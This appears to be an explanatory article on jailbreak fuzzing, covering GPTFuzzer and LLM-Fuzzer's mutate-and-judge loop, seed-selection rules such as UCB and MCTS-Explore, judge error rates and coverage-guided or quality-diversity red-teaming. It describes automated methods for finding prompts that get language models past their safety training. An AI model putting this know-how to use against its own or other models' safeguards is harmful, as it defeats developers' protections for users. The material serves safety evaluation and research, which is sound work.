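# Fuzzing for jailbreak prompts: seed selection, mutation and the influence of the initial templates

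## Fuzzing, jailbreak templates and the basic search loop

Jailbreak fuzzing automatically searches for prompts that make a language model give answers its developers trained it to withhold. A program takes a prompt from a collection, alters it, sends the result to the model and checks the reply. If the reply contains the withheld content, the program keeps the altered prompt and may alter it again later. The method comes from software testing, where fuzzing means feeding a program large numbers of random or partly random inputs to see which of them break it. *GPTFUZZER* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) applied it to jailbreaks with a tool of the same name.

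### Jailbreaks, templates and questions

The question is the harmful request. A template is reusable text with a placeholder for any question. The prompt sent to the model is the template with the question inserted, and it is a jailbreak if the model responds with content that its safety training should prevent.

Suppose a bookshop has trained its assistant never to give away the endings of detective novels. When asked "Who is the murderer?", the assistant declines to answer. A template might read "A member of our book club writes: [QUESTION] Please reply in two sentences." The program replaces the marker with the question and sends the whole text. If the assistant names the murderer, the prompt is a jailbreak. If it replies in two sentences without revealing the ending, the template has changed only the form of the answer. The same template can be used unedited for other questions, such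 as "Does the butler survive?" Testers search for templates rather than single prompts because a template that works on many questions points to a general gap in the training, while a single success may be an accident of wording.

People wrote the early templates by hand and shared them online, and there are few of them. Yu and colleagues took an existing collection, dropped the templates that did not suit their method and had 77 left. Hand-written templates can also stop working when a model is updated. One that worked on gpt-3.5-turbo-0301, an early 2023 version of ChatGPT, failed on the updated version. After the researchers put extra text in front of it, it worked on both. This is only one example, but it shows why developers and evaluators are interested in automated search. A fixed list of known templates mainly tests whether the developer has trained the model against that list, and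 a model that refuses all 77 may still comply with a slightly different one.

### From random characters to AFL

Fuzzing began when one of its inventors was working from home over a dial-up connection during a storm. Noise on the line added stray characters to his commands, and these crashed basic UNIX programs. Miller, Fredriksen and So (1989) tested the effect deliberately in *An Empirical Study of the Reliability of UNIX Utilities*. They wrote a generator of random characters, called it fuzz, and fed its output to 88 utilities on seven versions of UNIX. On the versions they tested in full, roughly a quarter to a third of the utilities crashed or hung. The study appeared in a journal in 1990, which is why fuzzing is usually dated to that year.

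The criterion for failure was deliberately crude. A program failed if it crashed or looped forever, and nobody checked whether its output was correct. A machine can therefore run the test thousands of times without a human reading the results. Jailbreak search has no signal that is equally easy to check, because harmful answers and refusals are both ordinary text.

Random input rarely gets past a program's first checks, so the code behind them goes untested. American Fuzzy Lop (AFL), which Michał Zalewski released in 2013, dealt with this by tracking which parts of the program each input reached. Zalewski describes the loop in the tool's documentation, *american fuzzy lop*. AFL loads the user's initial files into a queue, takes the next file, trims it as far as it can without changing the program's behaviour, and mutates it repeatedly, such as by flipping bits or splicing files together.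 It runs the program on every mutant. If a mutant causes a transition between two points in the code that no earlier input caused, AFL adds it to the queue. The cycle then repeats with the next file.

The last step is the important one. The fuzzer keeps any mutant that reaches new code, whether or not it crashes anything, so it can build on partial progress. AFL++'s *Technical Details*, a description of AFL's inner workings, reports a small test on GNU patch. Starting from a dummy text file, blind fuzzing reached 228 blocks of code, while AFL's method reached 1,765 in a comparable number of execution cycles. The difference is large, although the test covered only one program and the tool's own developer ran it.

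Most modern fuzzers share this outline. Klees, Ruef and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating Fuzz Testing*, reduce it to a few lines of pseudocode: choose an input, mutate it, run it, and keep it if the observation is "interesting". What a fuzzer can observe depends on its access to the program:

- A black-box fuzzer sees only what comes out. In the definition of Klees and colleagues it makes a single observation, namely whether the program crashed.
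- A grey-box fuzzer also collects some information about the run, such as the branches the program took.
- A white-box fuzzer analyses the code itself and works out which inputs would reach a given part of it.

*Hyperfuzzing* (2023) gives zzuf as an example of a black-box tool, AFL of a grey-box tool and SAGE of a white-box tool. These categories are not strictly separate. According to *The Art, Science, and Engineering of Fuzzing* (2018), a survey of the field, black-box fuzzers may also collect some information about their runs, and white-box fuzzers often rely on approximations. Changing a tool's settings can also change its category, as when Klees and colleagues turned AFL into a black-box fuzzer by switching off its coverage tracking.

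*Multi-target Coverage-based Greybox Fuzzing* (2026) distinguishes fuzzers by where their inputs come from. Generation-based fuzzers build inputs from scratch, while mutation-based fuzzers alter existing ones. AFL and GPTFuzzer are both mutation-based, so they need initial inputs.

### The GPTFuzzer loop

GPTFuzzer takes its structure from AFL but works with black-box access. It sends prompts to the model and reads the replies, without needing the model's weights or code.

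| Part of the search | AFL | GPTFuzzer |
|---|---|---|
| Object of the test | a program | a language model, the target model |
| Initial inputs | files from the user | hand-written templates, the initial seeds |
| Selection | next file in the queue | a template from the seed pool |
| Mutation | changes to bits and bytes | rewriting by a second language model, the mutator model |
| Execution | a run of the program on the file | a query with the question inside the template |
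| Feedback | new transitions in the code, crashes | the verdict of a judge on the reply |
| Inputs kept | those that reach new code | those that produce a jailbreak |

The first two of the published algorithm's nine lines load the initial seeds. Yu and colleagues accepted only templates that work with any question without manual editing, and they converted multi-turn templates into single-turn versions so that each attempt uses exactly one query. These seeds form the seed pool, which can grow during the run.

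Line 3 starts the loop, which runs until the query budget (the number of calls the run may make to the target model) is used up or another stopping condition is met. In line 4 the program selects one template from the pool, at random, in turn, or by a score that favours templates whose earlier variants did well. In line 5 it creates a new template, called a mutant, by applying a mutation operator, such as an instruction to the mutator model to shorten the template, rephrase it or merge it with another. In the bookshop example, the letter from the book club might become a call to a radio programme about books, with the placeholder unchanged.

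Line 6 inserts the question into the mutant, and line 7 sends the resulting prompt to the target model. Line 8 uses a judge, here a small classifier that the researchers trained on hand-labelled replies, to classify the reply as a jailbreak or not. If it is a jailbreak, line 9 adds the mutant to the seed pool, where later rounds can select it. Otherwise the program discards the mutant.

The analogy with AFL is weakest at this last step. AFL keeps an input that reaches a new branch of the program, even if it causes no crash. GPTFuzzer has no code coverage to measure, and its judge scores each reply only 1 or 0, so a mutant that almost worked on a question gets the same score as one that failed completely.

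### One question or many

The loop runs in two modes, and results from them answer different questions about a model.

In single-question mode, the program looks for any template that gets the model to answer one given question, and it stops at the first success. Yu and colleagues allowed 500 queries per question and counted the attempt as a failure if these ran out. Only successful mutants enter the pool, and the first success ends the run. If each question starts from a fresh pool, the pool therefore never grows during the search, and every template the program tries is one mutation away from an initial seed. The search amounts to repeated sampling of variants of the initial templates, and the selection rule determines which of those templates get the most attempts.

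In multi-question mode, the program combines each mutant with every question in a set and scores it by the share of questions on which the jailbreak succeeds. The 2023 experiment used 100 questions and a limit of 50,000 queries, enough to test 500 mutants. A mutant enters the pool if it succeeds on at least one question. The pool does grow in this mode, and improvements can accumulate over several generations. The score also provides some of the graded feedback that a single question cannot, because a template that succeeds on 30 questions ranks above one that succeeds on three.

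Software fuzzers differ in a similar way. Klees and colleagues note that libFuzzer stops at its first crash by default, while AFL keeps looking for more. Testers can use single-question mode to find out whether a sustained search can get a particular answer out of the model and how many queries that takes, or multi-question mode to find out whether there is a template that someone could copy and use for almost anything.

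### Counting successes

The usual measure is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of questions for which the attack finds a jailbreak. It means little without the number of templates used. For a single template, the ASR is the share of questions that the template breaks, as decided by the judge. The top-1 ASR is the ASR of the best template. For the top-5 ASR, the tester takes the five templates with the highest individual ASRs and tries them one after another on each question. The question counts as broken if any of the five succeeds.

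An invented example with three templates and five questions:

| Template | Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | ASR of the template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 40% |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 20% |

The top-1 ASR is 60%, from template A. The top-5 ASR is 80%, because there are only three templates, so all of them count, and together they break four of the five questions. The gain comes entirely from C, the weakest template, since A already breaks every question that B breaks. A tester who kept only the two templates with the highest individual rates would choose A and B and stay at 60%. A high top-5 ASR can therefore come from one strong template and four near-copies or from five templates that exploit different weaknesses, and the figure alone does not show which.

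A 2023 test by Yu and colleagues shows this effect. They tried their 77 hand-written templates, without mutation, on Llama-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta. The best template succeeded on 20 of 100 questions, the best five together on 47, and all 77 together on 54. All three are success rates for the same collection against the same model.

### The 2024 version

*LLM-Fuzzer* (Yu, Lin and colleagues, 2024), presented at the USENIX Security conference, is a later version of GPTFuzzer by the same four authors, so the two papers do not independently confirm each other. Both use the same loop and five mutation operators. On a copy of the project's code page, Yu and colleagues announce that USENIX Security has accepted the GPTFuzzer paper and link to *LLM-Fuzzer* as the proceedings version.

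The 2023 multi-question runs used all 100 questions, including the 54 that at least one unmodified template could already break on Llama-2-7B-Chat. For the 2024 version, the researchers assembled 100 questions that none of the 77 templates broke on either that model or gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, so the starting success rate was 0%. They also ran each experiment five times and reported averages with standard deviations. They renamed top-1 ASR "highest ASR" and top-5 ASR "ensemble ASR".

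Both modes now used the same questions and at most 50,000 queries in total, so their results can be compared directly. On Llama-2-7B-Chat, separate searches broke 90 of the 100 questions, at an average of about 345 queries per success. The best single template from the multi-question search broke about 58%, and the best five together broke about 85%. On gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, separate searches broke about 97 questions, the best template about 89%, and the best five about 93%. One template was therefore almost as effective as a hundred separate searches on gpt-3.5-turbo-0125, the weaker of the two models, but much less effective than them on Llama-2-7B-Chat. The averaging cannot have been done quite as the paper describes, because the average of five whole-number counts out of 100 must be a multiple of 0.2, and the reported 96.85 is not. This discrepancy is too small to affect the comparison.

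## Judging responses when there is no code coverage to measure

A faulty line of code does no harm until an input makes the program run it. AFL therefore keeps inputs that reach new code even if they crash nothing, so it can make progress for hours before its first crash.

Code coverage can't usefully guide a fuzzer that tests a language model. The software that runs the model performs the same sequence of calculations whether the reply is a refusal or a harmful answer, and only the numbers differ. One prompt runs practically all of the code, so later prompts have no new branches to reach. Yu and colleagues state in the 2024 paper that LLM-Fuzzer has neither code coverage nor crashes to guide it, and that it relies on the judge's verdict instead. The verdict becomes the reward, which is 1 or 0 for a single reply and the share of harmful replies for a batch. The fuzzer also uses the verdict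 to choose which template to mutate next.

"Coverage-guided" is a poor description of GPTFuzzer and most similar tools, because jailbreak success guides their search. The difference matters most on a well-defended model, where every mutated prompt may score 0, leaving the search with nothing to guide it. Researchers have looked for a more informative signal in the model's internal activity and in the variety of successful prompts.

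### Coverage inside the network

A neural network is made up of many small units, called neurons, that each output a number for a given input. Neuron coverage, the oldest measure of this kind, is the share of neurons whose output exceeds a chosen threshold for at least one input in the test set. If a set of prompts pushes 600 of 1,000 neurons over the threshold and a new prompt pushes ten others over it, coverage rises from 60% to 61%, and a fuzzer modelled on AFL would keep the new prompt. Guo, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models*, reviewed 89 papers on such methods, the earliest from 2017. They point out that these methods assume higher coverage makes errors more likely to turn up, and they list the link between coverage and errors as an open problem.

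The link has a solid basis in software, since a test cannot reveal bugs in code it never runs. A neuron is not a separate piece of logic that is either right or wrong, and whether it counts as covered depends on the threshold the tester sets. Ren, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Antidote or Placebo?*, ran ordinary texts through Meta's Llama-2 and measured 97% coverage at a threshold of 0.25 but only 37% at 0.75.

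*Understanding the Effectiveness of Coverage Criteria for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2024) tested neuron coverage on jailbreaks. Across four models, a test set that included jailbreak prompts had on average about 15% higher coverage than a set of ordinary questions, measured in the attention layers (the parts of the model that relate words to one another). Replacing some of the ordinary questions with paraphrases lowered coverage by about 4%. But coverage may rise with jailbreak prompts because the prompts are odd. Even in models without safety training, which have few refusals to get around, jailbreak prompts raised coverage more than plain harmful questions did. Zhou and colleagues suggest that this may be due to unusual templates and more varied output.

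They also ran a small search on Llama-2-7B-Chat. It started from five jailbreak prompts, and over five rounds GPT-4 rewrote the current prompts into 250 new ones. One version of the search used the rewrite that added the most coverage as the next seed, and the other used a random rewrite. The coverage-guided version produced 6, 11, 19, 24 and 32 successful prompts in the five rounds, against 2, 2, 6, 9 and 12 for the random one. Zhou and colleagues do not state whether each count includes the earlier rounds. If it does, 13% of the guided prompts and 5% of the random ones succeeded; if not, 37% and 12% did. Coverage guidance did much better either way, but the search covered only one model and started from only five seeds.

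The 2026 study by Ren and colleagues is larger, but it deals with misclassified texts and poor translations or summaries rather than jailbreaks. It tests whether coverage rises because the model makes an error or simply because the text is new. The researchers took 5,000 texts that a model classified correctly and made two sets of similarly slight changes, one that left the model's answers correct and one that made them wrong. Both raised coverage by almost the same amount. On decoder models, the type behind most chatbots, a measure that counts neurons exceeding their normal maximum rose by 21.8 percentage points when the answers stayed correct and by 22.6 points when they became wrong. Across all measures, the errors themselves added only about 0.32%.

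Coverage still helped a fuzzer to find errors. Random mutation of 1,000 starting texts led to 1,589 misclassifications in 10,000 attempts. Guiding the fuzzer with the basic neuron measure barely raised the number, to 1,604, but combining three measures raised it to 2,045, 29% more than random mutation. This fuzzer recorded each error as a result and returned an input to the queue only if it had raised coverage without causing an error. GPTFuzzer instead mutates its successes further and discards the rest.

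In both studies, coverage guidance was associated with more successes than random choice. This is probably because coverage measures variety, and a search that avoids repeating itself is more likely to succeed. Ren and colleagues found that coverage ranked more and less varied test sets in the right order in 26 of 33 comparisons on classification tasks. Neither study compared coverage with a judge's verdict as the guide, so they do not show that GPTFuzzer would do better with coverage. Measuring coverage also requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial models, and it can take a lot of storage. Zhou and colleagues needed 5.2 terabytes to store the internal states for 8,000 queries.

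*NeuronFuzz* (2026) uses the same kind of access for a different purpose. A small detector reads the model's neuron activations and turns them into a continuous safety score for the prompt, which gives the fuzzer more graded feedback than a verdict of 1 or 0. The fuzzer uses this score to rank candidates and choose mutations, so it needs fewer complete replies from the model. The score measures how strongly a prompt triggers the model's internal safety response, but it isn't a measure of coverage because it ignores how much of the network earlier prompts have already activated.

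### Coverage as variety of attacks

The other substitute needs no access to the network. *Rainbow Teaming* (2024) applies MAP-Elites, a search method from 2015 that divides possible solutions into a grid and keeps the best one found for each cell. For language models, one axis might be the type of risk and the other the style of attack. The grid and its contents are called the archive, and coverage is the share of cells filled. Unlike GPTFuzzer's pool of templates, the archive holds complete prompts that already include the request.

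In the bookshop example, the rows could be the secrets the assistant should keep (the murderer, the motive, the detective's fate) and the columns the styles of approach (role play, an appeal to authority, flattery). If forty prompts all use role play to make the assistant reveal the murderer, a fuzzer that counts only successes would report forty, but the prompts fill only one of the nine cells, so coverage is 11%.

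*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025), a thesis with a chapter on the method, describes the cycle. The program picks a stored prompt and, separately, a cell to aim for, such as "motive, appeal to authority". It rewrites the prompt to fit that cell and sends the new version to the target model. A judge then compares the reply with the one drawn by the prompt already in the cell, and the prompt that drew the more harmful reply is stored there. Because the judge compares two replies, it can also rank two failures, so the search can make progress in a cell before any prompt there has succeeded.

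Later versions change what the archive stores. *RainbowPlus* (2025) allows several prompts per cell if each scores at least 0.6 for quality and is not worded too similarly to the others. *Quality-Diversity Evolution for Discovering Diverse Vulnerabilities in LLM Safety* (2026) labels its cells by strategy and by encoding, the form used to disguise the request. The search then covers a smaller space, but developers can use the labels to identify each entry's type of attack and group the findings.

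It is hard to establish whether higher archive coverage goes with more jailbreaks. *Quality-Diversity Red-Teaming* (2025) reports higher coverage than all competing methods on every target model, along with a high attack success rate. But it compared complete methods that differ in several respects, so the comparison cannot show that coverage caused the successes. Its other main measure, the QD-score, adds up the quality of the prompts over all filled cells, so it rises almost automatically with coverage. Coverage also depends on a language model that decides which style each prompt belongs to, and a lenient one could count cells as filled by prompts that don't fit them. The researchers repeated the evaluation with an independent style judge, and their method still came out ahead.

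The tester defines the cells of an archive, whereas the branches of a program are already in its code. A full archive means that the search found something for every combination the tester thought of, but there is no empty cell to show that a weakness outside those categories was missed. All of these methods, like GPTFuzzer, also depend on something that can read a reply and assess how harmful it is.

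### GPTFuzzer's judge

Yu and colleagues began by defining what counts as a jailbreak. They sorted replies into four classes, which the bookshop assistant can illustrate for a prompt that asks it to play a gossiping librarian:

- Full refusal: the assistant declines to discuss the ending.
- Partial refusal: it plays the librarian but keeps the ending to itself.
- Partial compliance: it names the murderer and adds that readers really ought to find out for themselves.
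- Full compliance: it names the murderer without any warning.

The last two classes count as jailbreaks because both contain the content the model was supposed to withhold, with or without a warning. The fuzzer reduces the four classes to a reward of 1 or 0. This discards information that a graded reward could have used, for example by scoring a partial refusal higher than a flat one.

To train the judge, the researchers put 100 questions into each of the 77 hand-written templates and sent the 7,700 prompts to ChatGPT. The four of them labelled all the replies by hand in about three days and voted on the unclear ones. They used 80% of the labelled replies to fine-tune RoBERTa, a language model small enough to run locally, and kept 20% for validation. The 2023 paper compares this judge with four alternatives on the 1,540 validation replies. The true-positive rate is the share of real jailbreaks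 that a judge correctly flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless replies that it wrongly flags as jailbreaks.

| Judge | Accuracy | True-positive rate | False-positive rate | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 71.0% | 34.3% | 8.8% | under 1 second |
| OpenAI's moderation API | 67.6% | 12.7% | 3.3% | 4 min 21 s |
| ChatGPT (gpt-3.5-turbo-0613) | 87.8% | 87.8% | 12.3% | 9 min 15 s |
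| GPT-4 (gpt-4-0613) | 92.0% | 92.5% | 8.2% | 1 h 27 min |
| Fine-tuned RoBERTa | 96.2% | 94.1% | 2.7% | 37 s |

Keyword matching counts every reply without a stock refusal phrase as a jailbreak. It can miss partial compliance, where the forbidden content comes with an apology or a warning, and it can mistake an unusually worded refusal for a jailbreak. The moderation API, a service that flags content against OpenAI's usage policies, missed seven out of eight jailbreaks. Yu and colleagues suggest that it relies too much on openly toxic wording, which a calm list of instructions may not contain. GPT-4 came closest to RoBERTa but took about 140 times as long, a serious drawback in a search with tens of thousands of queries.

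The researchers made sure that no question appeared in both the training and validation sets, so the test shows that the judge can handle new questions. But all 77 templates appear in both sets, and the judge had seen replies to every one of them during training. During a search it must assess replies to mutants, which are new templates and may put the target model into roles or formats that none of the 77 produced. The labelled replies also came from ChatGPT, while the judge went on to assess Llama-2-7B-Chat, which may phrase its refusals differently. The judge's accuracy in actual use could therefore be higher or lower than the 96.2% measured in validation.

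### How errors add up during a search

Even if RoBERTa's error rates stay the same, the share of its jailbreak labels that are correct depends on how common real jailbreaks are among the replies. The rates in the table imply that about 35% of the validation replies were jailbreaks. At that rate, about 95% of RoBERTa's jailbreak labels were correct.

The more a target model resists jailbreaks, the larger the share of apparent successes that are false. Suppose that only 1% of 10,000 replies are real jailbreaks, and that the judge recognises 94% of them and has a false-positive rate of 1%. It correctly marks 94 of the 100 jailbreaks and wrongly marks 99 of the 9,900 harmless replies, so only about 49% of the 193 apparent successes are real. With the 2.7% false-positive rate from the table, it wrongly marks about 270 harmless replies, and only about 26% of the apparent successes are real.

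Repeated attempts make the judge's false positives a bigger problem. In single-question mode, the fuzzer makes up to 500 attempts and stops at the first positive verdict. If no template can break a question and the judge's errors are independent, the chance of at least one false success in *n* queries is 1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ, where *f* is the judge's false-positive rate.

| False-positive rate | Chance of a false success within 500 queries |
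|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 39% |
| 1% | 99% |
| 2.7% | over 99.99% |

A judge that wrongly flags one in a thousand harmless replies would be far better than any in the comparison above, but it would still label 39% of unbreakable questions as broken. Keeping that figure to 5% would require no more than one error in ten thousand harmless replies.

Independence is a pessimistic assumption here. Errors probably cluster on certain questions, such as those where even a harmless reply contains alarming vocabulary. For the same average error rate, clustering means that fewer questions are affected, each of them more often. The 2024 results for Llama-2-7B-Chat are consistent with this. About ten of the 100 questions went through 500 queries each without a positive verdict. If errors were spread evenly at a rate of 2.7%, the chance of that would be about one in a million per question, so the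 judge must have made far fewer errors on the replies to those questions. However, the results do not rule out a substantial share of false successes among the other 90. A steady false-positive rate of only 0.46% would be enough to produce 90 apparent successes against a model that never gave a harmful answer. Someone would have to re-judge the final replies to exclude that possibility.

Multi-question mode makes the top-1 ASR less sensitive to false positives but the seed pool more sensitive. At a false-positive rate of 2.7%, a useless mutant tried on 100 questions would collect two or three false successes. This hardly matters for the top-1 ASR, because the best template on Llama-2-7B-Chat scored about 58%. But one success is enough to admit a mutant to the seed pool, so if the errors are independent, a useless mutant has a 94% chance of getting in. The pool would then fill with templates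 that have never produced a jailbreak, and the fuzzer would use part of its budget mutating them. Requiring more successes for admission would prevent most of this, but it could discard templates that really do work on a single question.

### What recent tests of judges have found

Judges are still unreliable. Some overcount jailbreaks, while others miss many of them. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compares several judges with the majority vote of human raters on 596 replies from HarmBench, a standard collection of harmful requests and replies. A classifier trained for the task found 97.4% of the real jailbreaks, but only 83.5% of the replies it marked as jailbreaks were real ones. Three general-purpose language models were right about 81% to 94% of the replies they marked, but they found only 6% to 65% of the real jailbreaks. For every 100 real jailbreaks in the set, the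 classifier would report about 117 and the least sensitive language model at most seven, so the two would give very different success rates for the same attack on the same model.

High agreement between two automated judges does not replace a comparison with human judgments. In *TEMPLATEFUZZ*, Shen, Xiao and colleagues (2026) built a fuzzer that alters the chat template, the fixed markup that separates instructions, user text and replies in a model's input (unrelated to jailbreak templates). They used a keyword judge for speed, compared its verdicts with those of a model-based judge from the GPTFuzzer work, examined the disagreements by hand and added rules until the two agreed on more than 90% of replies. If the model-based judge is wrong on about 4% of replies, as it was in its own validation test, a keyword judge that agrees with it on exactly 90% is wrong on between about 6% and 14%.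 Human labels for a random sample of the replies would narrow that range.

Errors of this size can change which attack appears to be the best. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines the usual practice of counting an attack as successful if the judge marks any one of its samples. Best-of-N, an attack that makes many attempts, had the highest success rate in one of the comparisons. The researchers then multiplied each attack's success rate by the probability that a marked reply was a real jailbreak, and best-of-N dropped to last place because its many attempts had given the judge many chances to be wrong. The correction is rough because an attack with several marked replies to the same question deserves more confidence than an attack with one. It suits single-question fuzzing fairly well, though, because that search stops at the first marked reply, so there is only one to consider.

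*Did the LLM Answer the Question?* (2026) also finds that a reported success rate can depend more on the judge than on the attack. It proposes replacing the open question of whether a reply is harmful with a set of simpler tasks for a language model, designed to avoid false positives even if the judge misses some real jailbreaks. The tests used only small models, with judges of 8 to 12 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how well the method works with larger ones. Accepting some missed jailbreaks to avoid false positives is sensible for a fuzzer in single-question mode, because a false positive ends the search for that question. After a missed jailbreak, the search continues and may find another one with some extra queries.

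## How the fuzzer chooses which template to change next

A multi-question run is limited to 500 mutants. If the fuzzer spread them evenly over the 77 initial templates, each template would get six or seven. In the 2023 test by Yu and colleagues, 47 of those templates failed on all 100 questions against Llama-2-7B-Chat, so an even spread would use about 60% of the mutants on templates that had never worked on that model. A selection rule can do better by using the judge's verdicts during the run. But a few early verdicts are weak evidence, and a rule that gives them too much weight may miss a better template.

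### Random choice and round-robin

Random choice gives every template in the pool the same chance at each step. Round-robin, which GPTFuzzer borrows from AFL, goes through the pool in order and starts again at the end. The difference is largest early in a run. After 77 selections, round-robin has tried each initial template once, while random choice has missed about 28 of them on average.

Neither rule takes into account how well a template has done. A template whose mutants often succeed still gets more attempts indirectly, because it has more descendants in the pool. But a mutant can enter the pool by getting the model to answer just one question out of 100, so weak templates multiply almost as easily as strong ones.

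### The upper-confidence-bound rule

Statisticians know this kind of choice as the multi-armed bandit problem. A gambler has a row of slot machines with unknown payouts and must divide a fixed number of plays between the machines that have paid well so far and those with hardly any plays. The upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule gives each machine a score that combines its average payout with a bonus for being little tried, and it always plays the machine with the highest score. GPTFuzzer's version is:

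score = r̄ + c · √(2 ln N / (n + 1))

Here r̄ is the template's average reward, N is the number of iterations so far, n is the number of times the fuzzer has selected this template, and c is a constant that sets the weight of the bonus. The reward comes from the template's mutants, so r̄ measures how well the template works as a starting point for mutation. A template can therefore have a high r̄ even if it produces no jailbreaks itself.

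Suppose N is 100, template A has an average reward of 0.30 after 40 uses, and template B has an average of 0.10 after three.

| | Template A | Template B |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Uses | 40 | 3 |
| √(2 ln 100 / (n + 1)) | 0.474 | 1.517 |
| Score with c = 0.5 | 0.537 | **0.859** |
| Score with c = 0.1 | **0.347** | 0.252 |

With c = 0.5 the fuzzer chooses B, because three attempts are too few to rule it out. With c = 0.1 it chooses A, and the choice switches at about c = 0.19. If B's average stays at 0.10 and no other template interferes, the fuzzer with c = 0.5 will select B nine more times before it returns to A.

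The constant c matters a great deal in such a short run. At the 500th selection, a template that has failed six times out of six still scores 0.67 with c = 0.5 but only 0.13 with c = 0.1. With the higher value, the fuzzer keeps returning to failed templates until the budget runs out, while with the lower one it may drop a template after a few unlucky failures. Yu and colleagues were mainly worried about the second problem. If one template succeeds early, UCB may keep favouring it and its descendants, and the pool fills with variants of a single idea.

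### Tree search and MCTS-Explore

The researchers' answer was MCTS-Explore, a variant of Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which is best known from programs that play board games. UCB treats the pool as a flat list, in which a parent and its mutants have separate records. MCTS-Explore arranges the templates in a family tree, so that a mutant's result also counts for its ancestors. It works as follows:

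1. The fuzzer creates a root, which is not itself a template, and attaches all the initial templates to it. Each mutant that it keeps later becomes a child of the template it came from.
2. To make a selection, the fuzzer starts at the root and moves to the child with the highest score. The score is the UCB formula with the parent's visits as N and the child's visits as n.
3. After each move there is a probability p that the fuzzer stops and selects the template it has reached. Otherwise it keeps moving down until it comes to a template without children.
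4. The fuzzer mutates the selected template and tests the mutant. The reward is the share of questions that the mutant breaks. If this is above zero, the mutant joins the tree, and the fuzzer subtracts a penalty of α times the length of the path. If the result is below a minimum β, the fuzzer uses β instead.
5. It adds a visit to every node on the path and updates their average rewards. A failed mutant counts as zero and pulls the averages down.

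In the example above, the root has 100 visits, and with c = 0.1 the fuzzer moves from the root to A rather than B. If p is 0.1, it stops there one time in ten and mutates A. Otherwise it moves on to A's highest-scoring child. If a mutant of that child succeeds, the child, A and the root all receive credit, which makes the fuzzer more likely to choose A's branch again.

Early stopping fixes a weakness of plain tree search, which selects only templates without children. Under plain tree search, once a template's mutant joins the tree, the fuzzer can never mutate that template again, however good a starting point it is. The depth penalty is meant to keep the fuzzer from following one line of descent too far and neglecting other branches.

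Game programs that use Monte Carlo tree search usually play out possible continuations before choosing a move. Despite its name, MCTS-Explore simulates nothing and learns only from real queries. The system in *Better Red Teaming via Searching with Large Language Model* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is closer to the original idea. It uses a language model to predict how a line of testing would develop and to simulate its longer-term results.

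### What the depth penalty does to the reward

LLM-Fuzzer, the 2024 version, sets p to 0.1, α to 0.1 and β to 0.2. The path length includes the root, so an initial template has length 2 and a mutant of its mutant has length 4. If the fuzzer selects a template of length 4 and the new mutant succeeds on 50 of the 100 questions, the reward is 0.50. The penalty, α times the length, is 0.40 and lowers the reward to 0.10. This is below the minimum, β, so the fuzzer credits 0.20. If the mutant succeeds on only one question, the penalty lowers the reward from 0.01 to −0.39, and the fuzzer again credits 0.20.

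| Path length | Credit for a reward of 0.01 | Credit for 0.50 | Credit for 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.40 |

At length 4, every reward from 0.01 to 0.60 earns the same credit. The best templates that LLM-Fuzzer found on Llama-2-7B-Chat succeeded on about 58% of the questions on average. From that depth on, the rule would therefore give the best mutant of a typical run about the same credit as one that had worked once. This discards much of the graded feedback that makes multi-question mode attractive. It also magnifies the judge's mistakes, because a single false positive among 100 replies gives a useless mutant a credit of 0.20.

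The loss may not matter much. Yu and colleagues varied the three settings on Llama-2-7B-Chat and found fairly stable performance with α between 0.1 and 0.5, β between 0 and 0.5, and p between 0.1 and 0.3. With α at 0.5, the penalty is at least 1.0 even for a mutant of an initial template, so every success earns exactly β. The rule then counts only how often a template's mutants succeed on at least one question. If the fuzzer performs about as well in that case, the size of the reward can't be contributing much, and most of the benefit must come from distinguishing templates that sometimes work from those that never do.

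### Comparisons on Llama-2-7B-Chat

Both versions of the paper include an ablation experiment in which the researchers replaced only the selection rule. They kept the same 77 initial templates, mutation operators, judge and budget of 50,000 queries. All the runs used multi-question mode.

| Selection rule | Top-1 ASR, 2023 | Top-5 ASR, 2023 | Top-1 ASR, 2024 | Top-5 ASR, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
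| Random | 37% | 55% | 34.3% | 55.5% |
| Round-robin | 29% | 59% | 29.2% | 56.6% |
| UCB | 55% | 81% | 53.8% | 81.7% |
| Plain tree search | – | – | 50.2% | 78.4% |
| MCTS-Explore | 60% | 87% | 57.8% | 85.0% |

The three rules that use rewards do far better than the two that don't. In 2024, MCTS-Explore beat random choice by 23.5 percentage points on top-1 ASR. Yu and colleagues report a standard deviation of about 3 points for MCTS-Explore over five runs, so chance is very unlikely to explain the gap.

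MCTS-Explore leads UCB by only 4 points. The paper gives no standard deviation for the alternative rules, but if UCB's runs varied as much as those of MCTS-Explore, the 95% confidence interval for the difference would run from about −0.4 to 8.3 points. MCTS-Explore is probably somewhat better, but five runs of each are too few to rule out a tie. The gap in top-5 ASR is smaller, at 3.3 points, with a slightly larger spread between runs. Under the same assumption, the 7.6-point lead over plain tree search is better supported. Plain tree search, which lacks the two modifications, scored lower than the simple UCB formula, so the tree itself seems to contribute little.

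The researchers attribute MCTS-Explore's advantage to diversity. They drew the family tree of templates from each search, and UCB's tree had most of its growth on a few branches, while MCTS-Explore spread its attempts more evenly. The drawings fit the explanation, but they don't measure how different the templates were from one another. The gap between top-1 and top-5 ASR gives a rough indication of this. With MCTS-Explore, the other four templates broke about 64% of the questions that the best one had left unbroken, compared with about 60% for UCB. If MCTS-Explore's top templates are more varied, the difference is small.

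The ranking is the same in 2023 and 2024, but the two papers have the same authors, target model and initial templates. The 2024 questions are harder, so it is also odd that the scores fell by only two or three points.

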